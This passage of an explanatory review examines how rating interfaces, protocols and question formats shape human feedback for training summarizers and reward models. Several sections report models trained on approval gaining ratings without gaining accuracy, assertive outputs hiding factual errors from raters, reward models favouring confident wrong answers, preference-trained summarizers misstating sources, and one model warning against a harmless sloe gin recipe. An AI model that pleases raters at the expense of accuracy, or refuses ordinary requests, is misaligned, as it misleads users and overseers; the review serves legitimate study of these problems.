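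## What raters see and how the question is asked

Gooding and Mansoor, and the researchers who followed them, worked with answers that raters had already given. Developers can also influence the answers by changing what raters see, what they read first and what question they answer. Several experiments have tried this, and in one the change reversed the ranking of the summarizers. But most changed several things at once or used different raters for each version, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the format.

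### A new screen for experienced raters

In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six in-house raters at Google judge summaries of web articles on two versions of the rating screen. All six had done this work for at least six months, and Google paid them by the day so that they had no reason to rush. They saw five summaries of each article, some by language models and some by people. On the old screen, they picked the best one. The researchers interviewed the raters about their problems with that screen and then designed the new one, where raters ranked as many of their top choices as they liked and could click on a word to highlight it everywhere it appeared in the article and the summaries.

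Three raters judged each article, and each screen had 500 articles. Average kappa was 0.59 on the old screen and 0.46 on the new one. If raters chose each of the five summaries equally often, they agreed on the best one about 67% of the time on the old screen and 57% on the new one. With some 1,500 pairs of judgments per screen, the sampling error on each kappa is only about 0.02, so the drop is real. (The paper's table of rater pairs gives simple averages of 0.57 and 0.44, which is the same drop.)

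The cause is much less clear. The task changed along with the highlighter, and raters who have to rank several summaries may choose a different favorite from raters who only have to pick the best one. The raters also had six months of practice on the old screen and none on the new one. Each screen seems to have had its own batch of articles, and the second batch may have been harder. Gooding and colleagues blame the heavier task and the raters' unfamiliarity with the screen, but they acknowledge that the design can't separate these from the effect of the tool. Separating them would take at least four conditions, with raters doing each task both with and without the highlighter, on the same articles and after enough practice.

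Kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations on the new screen, up from 0.46. The researchers found this encouraging, but the rise could easily be chance. Even if those annotations covered 100 articles with three raters each, the sampling error would be about 0.04. If the rise was real, practice had restored almost half of the lost agreement.

The table of rater pairs suggests that the new task, rather than the highlighter, lowered agreement, though with only six raters the evidence is not conclusive. The two heaviest users of the highlighter, A5 and A6, lost 0.10 and 0.16 of their average agreement, while A1 and A4 used it less and lost 0.20 and 0.23. A3 never used it, and A3's average agreement with the others rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, while agreement among the other five fell from 0.63 to 0.43. That difference could be evidence against the highlighter, but A3 had also agreed least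 with everyone on the old screen and so had less agreement to lose.

All six raters said the highlighter was useful, including the one who never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that the raters, as employees, felt they ought to praise the new tool. The researchers therefore prefer to study what raters do on the screen, which the software can record.

### How raters read

The six raters highlighted 1,836 words, just over one per judgment, and 64% of them were nouns. The more often a word appeared in the article, the more often they highlighted it. They seem to have been checking whether each summary mentioned the article's main people, places and topics.

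Highlighting a word in both texts is a quick way to check coverage, but it does little to check accuracy. A rater who highlights "dresses" will find it in both the wedding post and summary A, but the match won't help them notice that the writer never doubted whether to try them on. Highlighting also won't show that a summary has swapped who did what to whom, because the nouns will still match.

The 64% figure needs some caution because the tool finds only repeated words, so it works well for names and topics but can't detect paraphrases. The paper also doesn't report what share of the articles' words were nouns. Raters may not have looked for the same things, either. On the 71 articles that the two heaviest users both judged, the words they both highlighted made up 22% of one rater's highlights and 56% of the other's.

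de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded raters' reading in more detail. They blurred all the text on the screen, so that participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three hundred people recruited online each compared ten pairs of chatbot responses, which gave three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs.

Participants went back to an earlier section in 54% of trials. They reread the chosen response in 38% of trials, the rejected response in 25% and the prompt in 26%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to the chosen response last, which suggests that they were confirming a decision more than testing it. Participants skipped an average of about 22 words in the rejected response and 16 in the chosen one, mostly near the end, so it appears that many had decided before they finished reading.

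This matters more for summaries, because a rater can't check a summary without consulting the source. If summary raters return to the source as rarely as these participants returned to the prompt, they make most of their accuracy judgments from memory. A Reddit post is usually longer and harder to remember than a chatbot prompt, so raters may go back to it more often, but de Langis and colleagues didn't test summaries. People may also reread more on an ordinary screen, because the blurred text made rereading laborious and some participants complained that it slowed them down.

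Participants agreed with each other on 59% of comparisons. Those who agreed were more likely to reread. Participants went back and forth between the two responses in about 18% of cases, more often when they disagreed. They also read more slowly when they disagreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The share of words they read was not related to agreement.

A hard pair probably causes both the hesitation and the disagreement, so it doesn't follow that making raters reread would raise agreement. Gooding and colleagues found something similar on their new screen, where the number of times raters changed their first choice was related to how much they agreed. Hesitation is a practical measure because it is visible even when only one rater judges a pair. But the differences are small. Raters who disagreed moved between sections an average of 2.56 times and those who agreed 2.42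 times, so very little can be inferred from this measure about any single judgment.

### With and without the source

Raters can judge a summary only against the text they are shown. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) used four protocols to evaluate 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles. In three of them, raters scored each summary from 1 to 5. They saw the summary alone in one protocol, with the article in another, and with the human-written reference in the third.

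The fourth protocol breaks the judgment into small pieces. The researchers first split each reference into atomic facts, meaning statements too simple to divide further. Raters then checked whether each fact appeared in the summary. The score is the share of facts found, with a deduction for summaries longer than the reference:

score = (facts found / facts in the reference) × exp(min(0, (1 − L/R) / 2)),

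where L is the length of the summary and R is the length of the reference. A summary 40% longer than the reference keeps exp(−0.2), or 82%, of its score.

The table shows how well raters agreed under each protocol, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does. The other columns show correlations across the 12 systems.

| What raters judged | Agreement between raters | Correlation with scores given with the article | Correlation with scores given with the reference | Correlation with length |
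|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.35 | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.83 |
| Summary with the article | 0.22 | n/a | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| Summary with the reference | 0.27 | −0.25 | n/a | −0.55 |
| Atomic facts | 0.76 | −0.09 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

With only 12 systems, correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so −0.25 is consistent with no relationship. The correlation of 0.93 is about three standard deviations above zero. Raters who had the article ranked the systems in almost the same order as raters who saw only the summaries.

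Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that raters have general preferences about summaries and that these may influence their judgments even when they have the article. Length is an obvious candidate, since both sets of scores follow it closely. It doesn't explain everything, though. Removing the effect of length from both sets of scores leaves a correlation of

(0.926 − 0.833 × 0.875) / √((1 − 0.833²)(1 − 0.875²)) ≈ 0.74.

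A more charitable explanation is that clear, informative summaries look good whether or not the rater has read the article. The researchers tested this with four people who had scored summaries of about 20 articles under both protocols. These raters' scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with their own scores without it, but at only 0.19 with the average of other people's scores with the article. If reading the article had determined the scores, people who had read the same article should have agreed with each other more than that. The sample is small, but the result supports the researchers' interpretation.

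Raters also agreed with each other more when they hadn't seen the article (0.35 against 0.22). Reading the article gives raters more to consider and miss, while those who haven't read it may easily form the same first impression. A project could therefore raise its agreement rate by showing raters less, but its data would be worse.

OpenAI's 2020 raters had to write down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the post, so they first formed an impression from the summary alone. It is unclear whether this made the impression harder to revise or made raters notice how it differed from the post.

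### A ranking that reversed

The choice of protocol had a large effect on the results for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Liu and colleagues used a version trained on human demonstrations and on outputs that people had rated highly. BART, BRIO and T0 are smaller models trained more directly for summarization.

| Summaries from | Summary alone | With the article | With the reference | Facts found | Words |
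|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% | 61.6 |
| Human writers (references) | 2.85 | 2.94 | n/a | n/a | 54.9 |

GPT-3 came first under the two protocols without a reference summary and last under the two with one. Length can't explain its lead over BART, because their summaries were equally long on average. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may become good at pleasing raters in general without becoming better at the task. Their results are consistent with that, but don't show that human feedback caused GPT-3's rankings, because GPT-3 also differed from the other models in size and many other ways.

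The reference-based results aren't necessarily more accurate. BART and BRIO had learned to imitate CNN/DM references, which gives them an advantage when raters look for similarity to those references. Resembling the references also doesn't guarantee a good summary, since raters gave the references themselves the lowest scores in the table and OpenAI's 2020 review had found key points missing from some of them.

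The atomic facts have the same weakness, despite the high agreement. Raters can easily check whether a summary mentions a particular fact, but whoever wrote the reference has already made the harder decision about which facts belong in the summary. The check also detects only missing facts. A summary that contains every fact in the reference plus an invented one loses points only if the addition makes it too long. The researchers also had to write the facts for their full benchmark themselves, which took about 150 hours.

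Anyone using human scores to validate an automatic metric must also choose whether raters see the reference summary or the article. Across the 12 systems, the basic version of ROUGE had a rank correlation of 0.84 with scores from raters who saw the reference and −0.21 with scores from raters who saw the article. Because ROUGE also relies on the reference, it looks like a good metric only when raters do too.

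Raters who compare summaries for training reward models usually see the source article and no reference summary, so their task most resembles the protocol that shows the article. If first impressions dominate raters' judgments in that protocol, the reward model will learn those too. Some of these impressions, such as a liking for clear sentences, presumably reflect what readers want, but others are unrelated to whether the summary matches its source.

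### Scores against comparisons

Developers also have to choose whether to ask raters for scores or comparisons. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for 500 pairs of responses to general instructions. Thirteen people scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. Four people judged each item in each format, and the main analysis combined the answers of three. The researchers then checked whether the higher-scoring response also won the direct comparison.

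| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result on 40.6% of pairs. On 45%, one format produced a tie and the other picked a winner. On 14.2%, they picked opposite winners, which is about a third of the pairs where both picked a winner. The paper emphasizes that the formats disagree on 60% of comparisons, a figure that combines both kinds of disagreement.

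Some of this disagreement must come from differences between raters, since different raters used each format. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth rater's comparison matched the combined verdict of the other three 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side called the pair equal. Applying the same rule to the table gives 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%. So verdicts from the two formats matched about as often as one rater's comparison matched the verdict of others using the same format. The comparison between formats combined three answers on each side, which should have raised agreement somewhat above the single-rater figure. The format therefore probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the 60% figure implies.

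GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, which makes for a cleaner test in one respect because the same model made both sets of judgments. Its scores and comparisons differed on 58% of pairs but gave opposite winners on only 9%. Part of the mismatch still reflects GPT-3.5's unreliability as a judge. The researchers recorded a tie whenever it changed its answer after they reversed the order of the responses, which happened on nearly half of the pairs.

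In a third format, raters saw both responses side by side and gave each one a score. On 58% of pairs, these scores implied a different result from the scores given to responses shown alone, even though both formats used the same 1–7 scale. Seeing the alternative may change what people notice, whatever form their answer takes. A response that seems adequate by itself can look thin next to a fuller one. Ordinary disagreement between raters could also produce much of this mismatch, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

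It is also unclear which qualities each format favors. According to the abstract, people score dense responses higher but prefer accurate ones in comparisons. In an example from the main text, people instead preferred a response for its density in the comparison and penalized it for density in the scores. A more consistent finding is that the two formats conflict mainly on pairs of similar quality, where a small change in emphasis can change the answer. Unlike in the summary studies, length had no visible effect in this dataset, where preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words.

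### What each format does to the trained model

Scores and comparisons call for different reward models. With scores, Bansal and colleagues rescaled each answer to a number a between 0 and 1 and trained the reward model f to predict it by minimizing

(σ(f(x, y)) − a)².

Training on comparisons used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and left out ties. In theory, scores have an advantage because they place responses to all prompts on a common scale, which comparisons can't do. But raters then have to apply the same standard to every prompt, which is hard. OpenAI's raters had already struggled to give consistent scores in 2019.

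The researchers trained both reward models on GPT-3.5's answers because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. This test can't benefit from the common scale, because best-of-64 only compares responses to the same instruction. People judged the chosen responses against responses from an OpenAI model, again using both formats. The table shows how many percentage points higher Alpaca's win rate was than when its response was chosen at random.

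| Reward model trained on | Increase when people compared responses | Increase when people scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each reward model does best when the evaluation uses the same format as its training. Almost all the evidence for this is in the first column, where the model trained on comparisons leads by 5.9 points, about two standard errors. In the second column, the model trained on scores leads by only 0.7 points, well within the sampling error.

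The same results would also fit a simpler explanation, that comparisons are better for training and scores are too coarse to show it. In the earlier test, scores produced ties on 41% of the human-judged pairs, against 31% for comparisons. Each tie counts as half a win for both sides, which pulls win rates toward 50%. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern as the human evaluators, so the result probably isn't specific to one group of raters, but that doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

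A developer who both trains on comparisons and evaluates with them might report twice the improvement that scores would show. Using the same question for training and evaluation carries a similar risk to using the same raters, and hiring new raters doesn't remove it.

### How much detail to keep

Developers can still simplify the scale after raters have answered, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it trained without using raters' confidence. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used toxicity judgments to test what is lost in this kind of simplification.

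Researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers then made two coarser versions of the toxicity answers. The three-point version kept only "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", and the two-point version also dropped the neutral answers. They used DPO to train seven models on each version. Training on the five-point version reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on the two-point version.

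All three versions came from the same answers, so the experiment measures the loss from discarding detail afterward, not how people would have responded to a shorter scale. If the only options had been "toxic" and "not toxic", someone who chose "neutral" would have had to choose one of them, and the experiment doesn't show which. Dropping the neutral answers also removes data, so some of the 22% might come from having fewer answers to train on.

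The same problem affects a larger result in the paper. Training on every participant's answer reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority answer for each response. Ali and colleagues attribute this to preserving disagreement. But each response had about three raters, so keeping every answer also produced roughly three times as many training examples. Reward models in the chatbot project CharacterFlywheel gained nothing from keeping conflicting answers. This finding doesn't strictly contradict the toxicity result, which concerns the behavior of trained models, but it is a reason not to rely on the 53% figure.

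Asking participants about several qualities separately showed mixed opinions that one overall answer would have hidden. Among the responses they called emotionally aware, they called 21% toxic and 34% stereotypically biased.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

All of these studies aim to record the rater's answer as accurately as possible. Every reward model relies on an assumption about how people turn what they value into choices, and researchers usually try to make that assumption fit people better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to bring people's answers closer to the assumption.

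The experiments used a simple game in which a vehicle delivers goods on a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants learned these values and then compared short stretches of driving. They could do this in at least two ways. They could add up the points earned in each stretch, which the paper calls partial return, or judge how far each stretch fell short of the best possible driving, which it calls regret.

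Suppose one vehicle drives three squares away from the goal and collects two coins, while another drives three squares toward the goal and collects none. The first scores −3 + 2 = −1 and the second scores −3. The first vehicle is now six moves further from the goal than the second, so if there are no other coins worth collecting, it has fallen 4 points short of the best possible result, while the second hasn't fallen short. Under the logistic formula, the probability of preferring the first vehicle is σ(−1 − (−3)) = 88% for a person who adds up points and σ(0 − 4) = 2% for a person who judges by regret. An algorithm that assumes the wrong method will be badly wrong about what the person values.

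The researchers tried three ways of steering participants toward one method or the other:

- They displayed each stretch's partial return or regret on the screen, with around 40 people per group. Both versions clearly moved people's choices toward the intended method.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with 10 people per group. This also worked for both. When people then moved to a different game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, which the researchers put down to fatigue.
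- They changed only the question, with 9 people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward partial return, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect.

Displaying the quantities isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the true reward in advance. Changing the question is easy, but the effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third method, but the question significantly shifted answers toward regret. In most cases, steering people helped the algorithm recover a reward that led to near-optimal driving. One exception was training people to use partial return in the original game, which made their choices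 fit the assumption better but led to poor results.

The purpose of asking people is to find out what they want. If developers train them to answer in whatever way is mathematically convenient, their answers may fit the algorithm closely only because of the training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply to this objection that they change only how a person expresses their underlying reward, not the reward itself. On this view, the training is like explaining to a survey respondent what the numbers on the scale mean.

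In the driving game, the reply is convincing because the researchers taught everyone the same point values. They therefore knew the underlying reward and could check whether the algorithm recovered it. When the steered answers led to better driving by those values, the steering had made the answers more informative. There is also no neutral alternative. Asking "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to choose a method of comparing the paths, and the algorithm will still assume one of them.

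Raters comparing summaries are not given a list of point values. A person reading the two summaries of the wedding post may have no settled view of how much coverage is worth an error, and may form one only when asked. The paper itself describes human judgments in RLHF as better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. That description is sensible, but it weakens the reply that the underlying reward is the same. If there is no stable underlying reward, there is nothing to stay the same, and changing the question may change what the reward model measures.

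How much this matters depends on what the raters are there to do. In Coyne's extension role, training them to answer in a particular way is legitimate, and OpenAI did much the same in 2020. If researchers are trying to learn what Reddit readers want, the same training could erase the preferences they are trying to measure. A more specific question can still help, as long as it makes clear what the researchers want to know. "Which summary would you rather read?" and "Which summary is more accurate?" are both fair questions about the wedding post, and the same rater could choose a different summary for each.

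The paper's methods don't carry over directly, because partial return and regret differ only when a task has several steps, and a rater judges a summary as a single finished text. Its test could carry over. The paper measured both how closely the steered answers fit the algorithm's assumption and how well the resulting policy drove. An equivalent test for a summarizer would be to change the question, train a policy on the answers, and see whether people who read only its summaries understand the original posts better.

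## One overall score and the errors it misses

A rater who picks the better summary, or gives it a score, combines coverage, accuracy, style and everything else into one answer, which doesn't record how much each quality counted. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to estimate those weights afterwards in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source carried little weight, probably in large part because raters miss most of them.

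### Which errors lower the score

The researchers collected 900 outputs for three tasks: summarizing news articles, describing products and answering "how to" questions. Four language models generated most of them, and people wrote the rest. The published results pool the three tasks, so they are only partly about summaries.

One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar, exceeding a chatbot's limits (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. Another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

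A factual error here is a claim that is false in the world, whatever the request said. Inconsistency, often called unfaithfulness in papers, means misrepresenting the request, which for a summary includes the source text. A summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but contains a factual error. Summary A of the wedding post is unfaithful, which a rater can tell only by reading the post.

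To connect the two sets of judgments, the researchers fitted

score ≈ baseline − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀,

where each e records whether an error is present and each w is the number of points it costs. They used lasso regression, which adds a charge for large weights (here 0.01 times the sum of their sizes) and so sets the least useful ones to exactly zero. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

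The lasso penalty doesn't explain why refusal ranked first. In the usual form of lasso, the penalty lowers the weight of an error found in a share p of outputs by about 0.01 / (p(1 − p)), if errors occur independently. Raters marked refusals in about 1.9% of outputs and factual errors in 6.0%, so the penalty lowers the weight of refusal by 0.54 points and that of factual errors by 0.18. By the same formula, an error found in 1% of outputs must lower the overall score by more than a full point to keep any weight. The zero weights for rare errors, such as harmful content, are therefore weak evidence about whether raters mind them.

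A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters noticed them and didn't care, or that they didn't notice. The pay suggests that many didn't notice. Raters earned £0.30 for scoring a pair of outputs and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and the median pay was over £13 an hour. The median rater therefore spent less than 85 seconds scoring a pair, including reading the input, and less than three minutes checking one. Only the error checkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, not the raters who gave overall scores.

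The error checkers also gave each output an overall score, and in almost every case their scores followed the errors more closely than the other group's did. Asking about errors thus changes what an overall score measures, although some raters may only have wanted their score to match the errors they had just marked. It also lowered the ranking of the human-written references. The error checkers scored them lowest of the five (3.50, just below one model's 3.51), while the other group ranked them third. The paper's claim that the references got the lowest overall scores is therefore true only among the error checkers.

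### Marking true statements as false

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters could judge each error separately. They sometimes showed raters an output that the same model had written for a different input, as if the summary of the wedding post appeared under a post about dog fleas. The swap makes the summary irrelevant and a misrepresentation of the post, but it doesn't make the summary less true or more likely to contradict itself.

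Raters gave these misplaced outputs the lower score over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked the outputs down for relevance and inconsistency, but not for repetition, refusal or format. However, they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first and then find errors that fit it. Some raters may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong about this input", despite the instructions, but that wouldn't explain the extra self-contradictions. The effect is probably smaller for ordinary outputs, which are rarely this bad.

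The agreement figures are less reassuring than they look. The researchers report Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance, and found 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. For a yes-or-no mark, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of outputs marked. If two raters each marked a random 10% of outputs, they would agree on 82% of them, and AC1 would be

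(0.82 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.78.

Kappa would be 0. An AC1 of 0.64 is therefore compatible with raters who mostly mark different factual errors.

### Assertive text hides mistakes

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models an extra instruction that raters couldn't see. It asked for an answer that was cautious and uncertain, assertive and persuasive, written in simple words, or written in complex, technical language. The 1,500 outputs included some written with no extra instruction. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each error type. The table leaves out refusals.

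| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: raters | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Leaving aside the simple and complex versions, the researchers found the most factual errors in assertive outputs and the fewest in cautious ones, while raters found the reverse. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the factual errors in assertive text, compared with up to 57% in cautious text. Cautious outputs probably had a lower true error rate because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

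The samples are small. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The gap between researchers and raters is 17 percentage points wider for assertive text, or about 2.2 standard errors. For inconsistency, the corresponding difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the evidence on faithfulness to the source is weaker. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognize assertive answers.

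Complex language didn't have the same effect. Raters marked about as many factual errors in complex text as in simple text, while the researchers found somewhat fewer.

Raters marked repetition in 1.2% of assertive outputs, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. Anyone can spot repetition without looking anything up, so raters' reluctance to look things up can't fully explain the errors they missed. An assertive tone may improve their general impression of an output and so make every kind of error seem less likely.

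Across outputs, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. But the raters who judged tone answered the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and good answers are usually persuasive. The hidden instructions to be assertive or cautious test cause and effect better. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly. The cautious one lowered them more, but it also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals. Tone alone may therefore have a modest effect on overall scores. Its effect on whether raters notice errors matters more for training, because a reward fitted to their judgments would penalize a false claim less when the policy states it confidently.

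### Does training on preferences make models more assertive?

The experiments support the claim that tone distorts raters' judgments of errors. Hosking and colleagues also suggest that training on those judgments makes models more assertive, but they have much less evidence for this. At a given quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than Command 52B from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. Llama 2 was the only model in the study trained with reinforcement learning on its own fresh outputs. However, Command was also trained on preference scores, and the two models differ in size, data and developer. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and ask for a test that starts from equivalent models.

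In one of their own examples, however, Llama 2 was asked for a sloe gin recipe, with no hidden instruction, and it warned that making sloe gin might be illegal and suggested alternatives. Preference training can apparently teach caution too, depending on what raters are told to value.

Reward models seem to favor confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five on question answering, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began that way, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The experiment doesn't show that this preference comes from human raters, and summaries rarely open with such a phrase.

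Fein and colleagues reduced the preference without collecting new data. They averaged a reward model's internal state over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as a direction p (scaled to length 1), and removed that direction from each new state h:

h_new = h − (p · h)p.

Afterwards, the reward models tended to give higher scores to direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and to hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. The method worked less well on more complicated biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

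Removing a preference for confidence is useful only if the remaining hedges help readers tell wrong statements from correct ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging all the incorrect statements and no others cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and did not significantly affect acceptance of correct ones. When the model's own uncertainty determined which statements to hedge, 13 of the 42 hedged statements were correct, and none of the changes in acceptance was significant.

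### Recent evidence on summaries

Raters still overlook errors when asked only whether a summary is faithful. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule on four benchmarks. They had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined each model's results by taking either the minimum, so that one bad sentence fails the summary, or the average. The human labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

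The researchers then looked at summaries that were labeled faithful even though all five models had flagged the same sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of them per benchmark and confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. HaluEval's labels may partly reflect where a summary came from, because the benchmark includes CNN/DM reference summaries, which often contain leftover website text.

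Averaging accuracy across sentences favors long summaries. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being accurate, a three-sentence summary is error-free 86% of the time and an eight-sentence one only 66%. A rater who averages would judge both about 95% accurate, so the extra sentences would improve coverage while barely lowering perceived accuracy.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compares models trained on overall human preferences between TL;DR summaries with versions trained only for factual consistency. To train for consistency, the researchers generated pairs of similar summaries, scored them with two automatic metrics, and kept the pairs where both metrics favored the same summary. The table shows AlignScore, a separate automatic measure of whether the source supports the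 summary. The last column shows how often ChatGPT, judging overall quality, picked the consistency-trained model's summary over the preference-trained model's.

| Model | Before preference training | Trained on overall preferences | Trained on consistency | Consistency version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 42.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 39.2% |

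Training on overall preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models, yet ChatGPT still preferred the less consistent summaries, tending to choose those with more detail. This fits the idea that training on approval can raise approval without raising correctness, but the drops aren't equally convincing. LLaMA's drop is small. BART's coherence score also fell sharply, which suggests that its training went badly. For GPT-J, FactCC, another automatic measure of factual consistency, rose. In 2020, human raters had scored OpenAI's preference-trained summaries as more accurate than the supervised model's. Either accuracy improved in that study, or the raters missed errors of the kind AlignScore is meant to detect.

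Preference training can also make a summarizer less faithful by rewarding something else. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what language models tend to treat as true. A summarizer should report the claim either way. After supervised training, the open model Tulu-3 70B summarized conflicting claims faithfully 4.2 percentage points less often than agreeing ones. After DPO, the gap was 31.2 points. On health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the source, with no sign of the change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

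The researchers suggest that this happens because the preference data treats faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse option. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO still widened the gap by 11.5 points in a run without safety data. The problem also doesn't affect summaries generally. On topics where models hold no firm belief, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time when asked directly for a summary.

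### Sources too long to read

The raters in these studies could have read the source, but a document of 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words and takes roughly 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A rater with only two minutes can still judge whether a summary is clear and confident. Liu and colleagues' raters ranked systems in almost the same order with and without a news article, so raters may well rely on such impressions even more when the source is long. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Context Matter?* that raters must understand a long and perhaps technical source before they can look for unsupported claims.

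Models that developers might use for this job have struggled with it too. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four language models that write out a judgment between two responses. Most did well with sources under 1,000 tokens, but by 4,000 tokens all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Some answers failed because they were in the wrong format, which explains how a model can do worse than guessing. Special training raised one 8B model's average across the full benchmark from 31.3% to 43.9%, compared with 37.5% for random choice.

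The 4,000-token result comes from question answering and reasoning. The benchmark also includes summaries, but it ranks them by their overlap with a reference, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. Xu and colleagues tested faithfulness as one part of a 2,000-pair benchmark. In early 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% across the whole benchmark on "consistent accuracy", which normally means picking the right response whichever of the two is shown first. Guessing would score 25%. Newer models may do better on both tests.

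### Rating each quality separately

An obvious remedy is to ask raters about accuracy separately. Under the human evaluation guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters score informativeness, faithfulness and two other qualities independently before ranking the summaries. Separate scores would at least reveal the trade-off between consistency and relevance seen in Gooding and Mansoor's reward models.

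Asking a separate question about factual errors doesn't ensure that raters find them. Hosking and colleagues' raters had such a question and still marked only about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest asking about each sentence instead of the whole summary. But the same averaging appeared within sentences, where raters accepted some that contained an unsupported detail. Judging smaller units leaves less room for averaging but takes longer.

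Developers also need a rule for combining separate ratings into one preference, which makes explicit how they prioritize the qualities being rated. Xu and colleagues put faithfulness first, use completeness only when two responses are equally faithful, and consider conciseness last. That rule favors summary B of the wedding post, whereas OpenAI's 2020 instructions seemed to favor A.

### Better raters, or more of them

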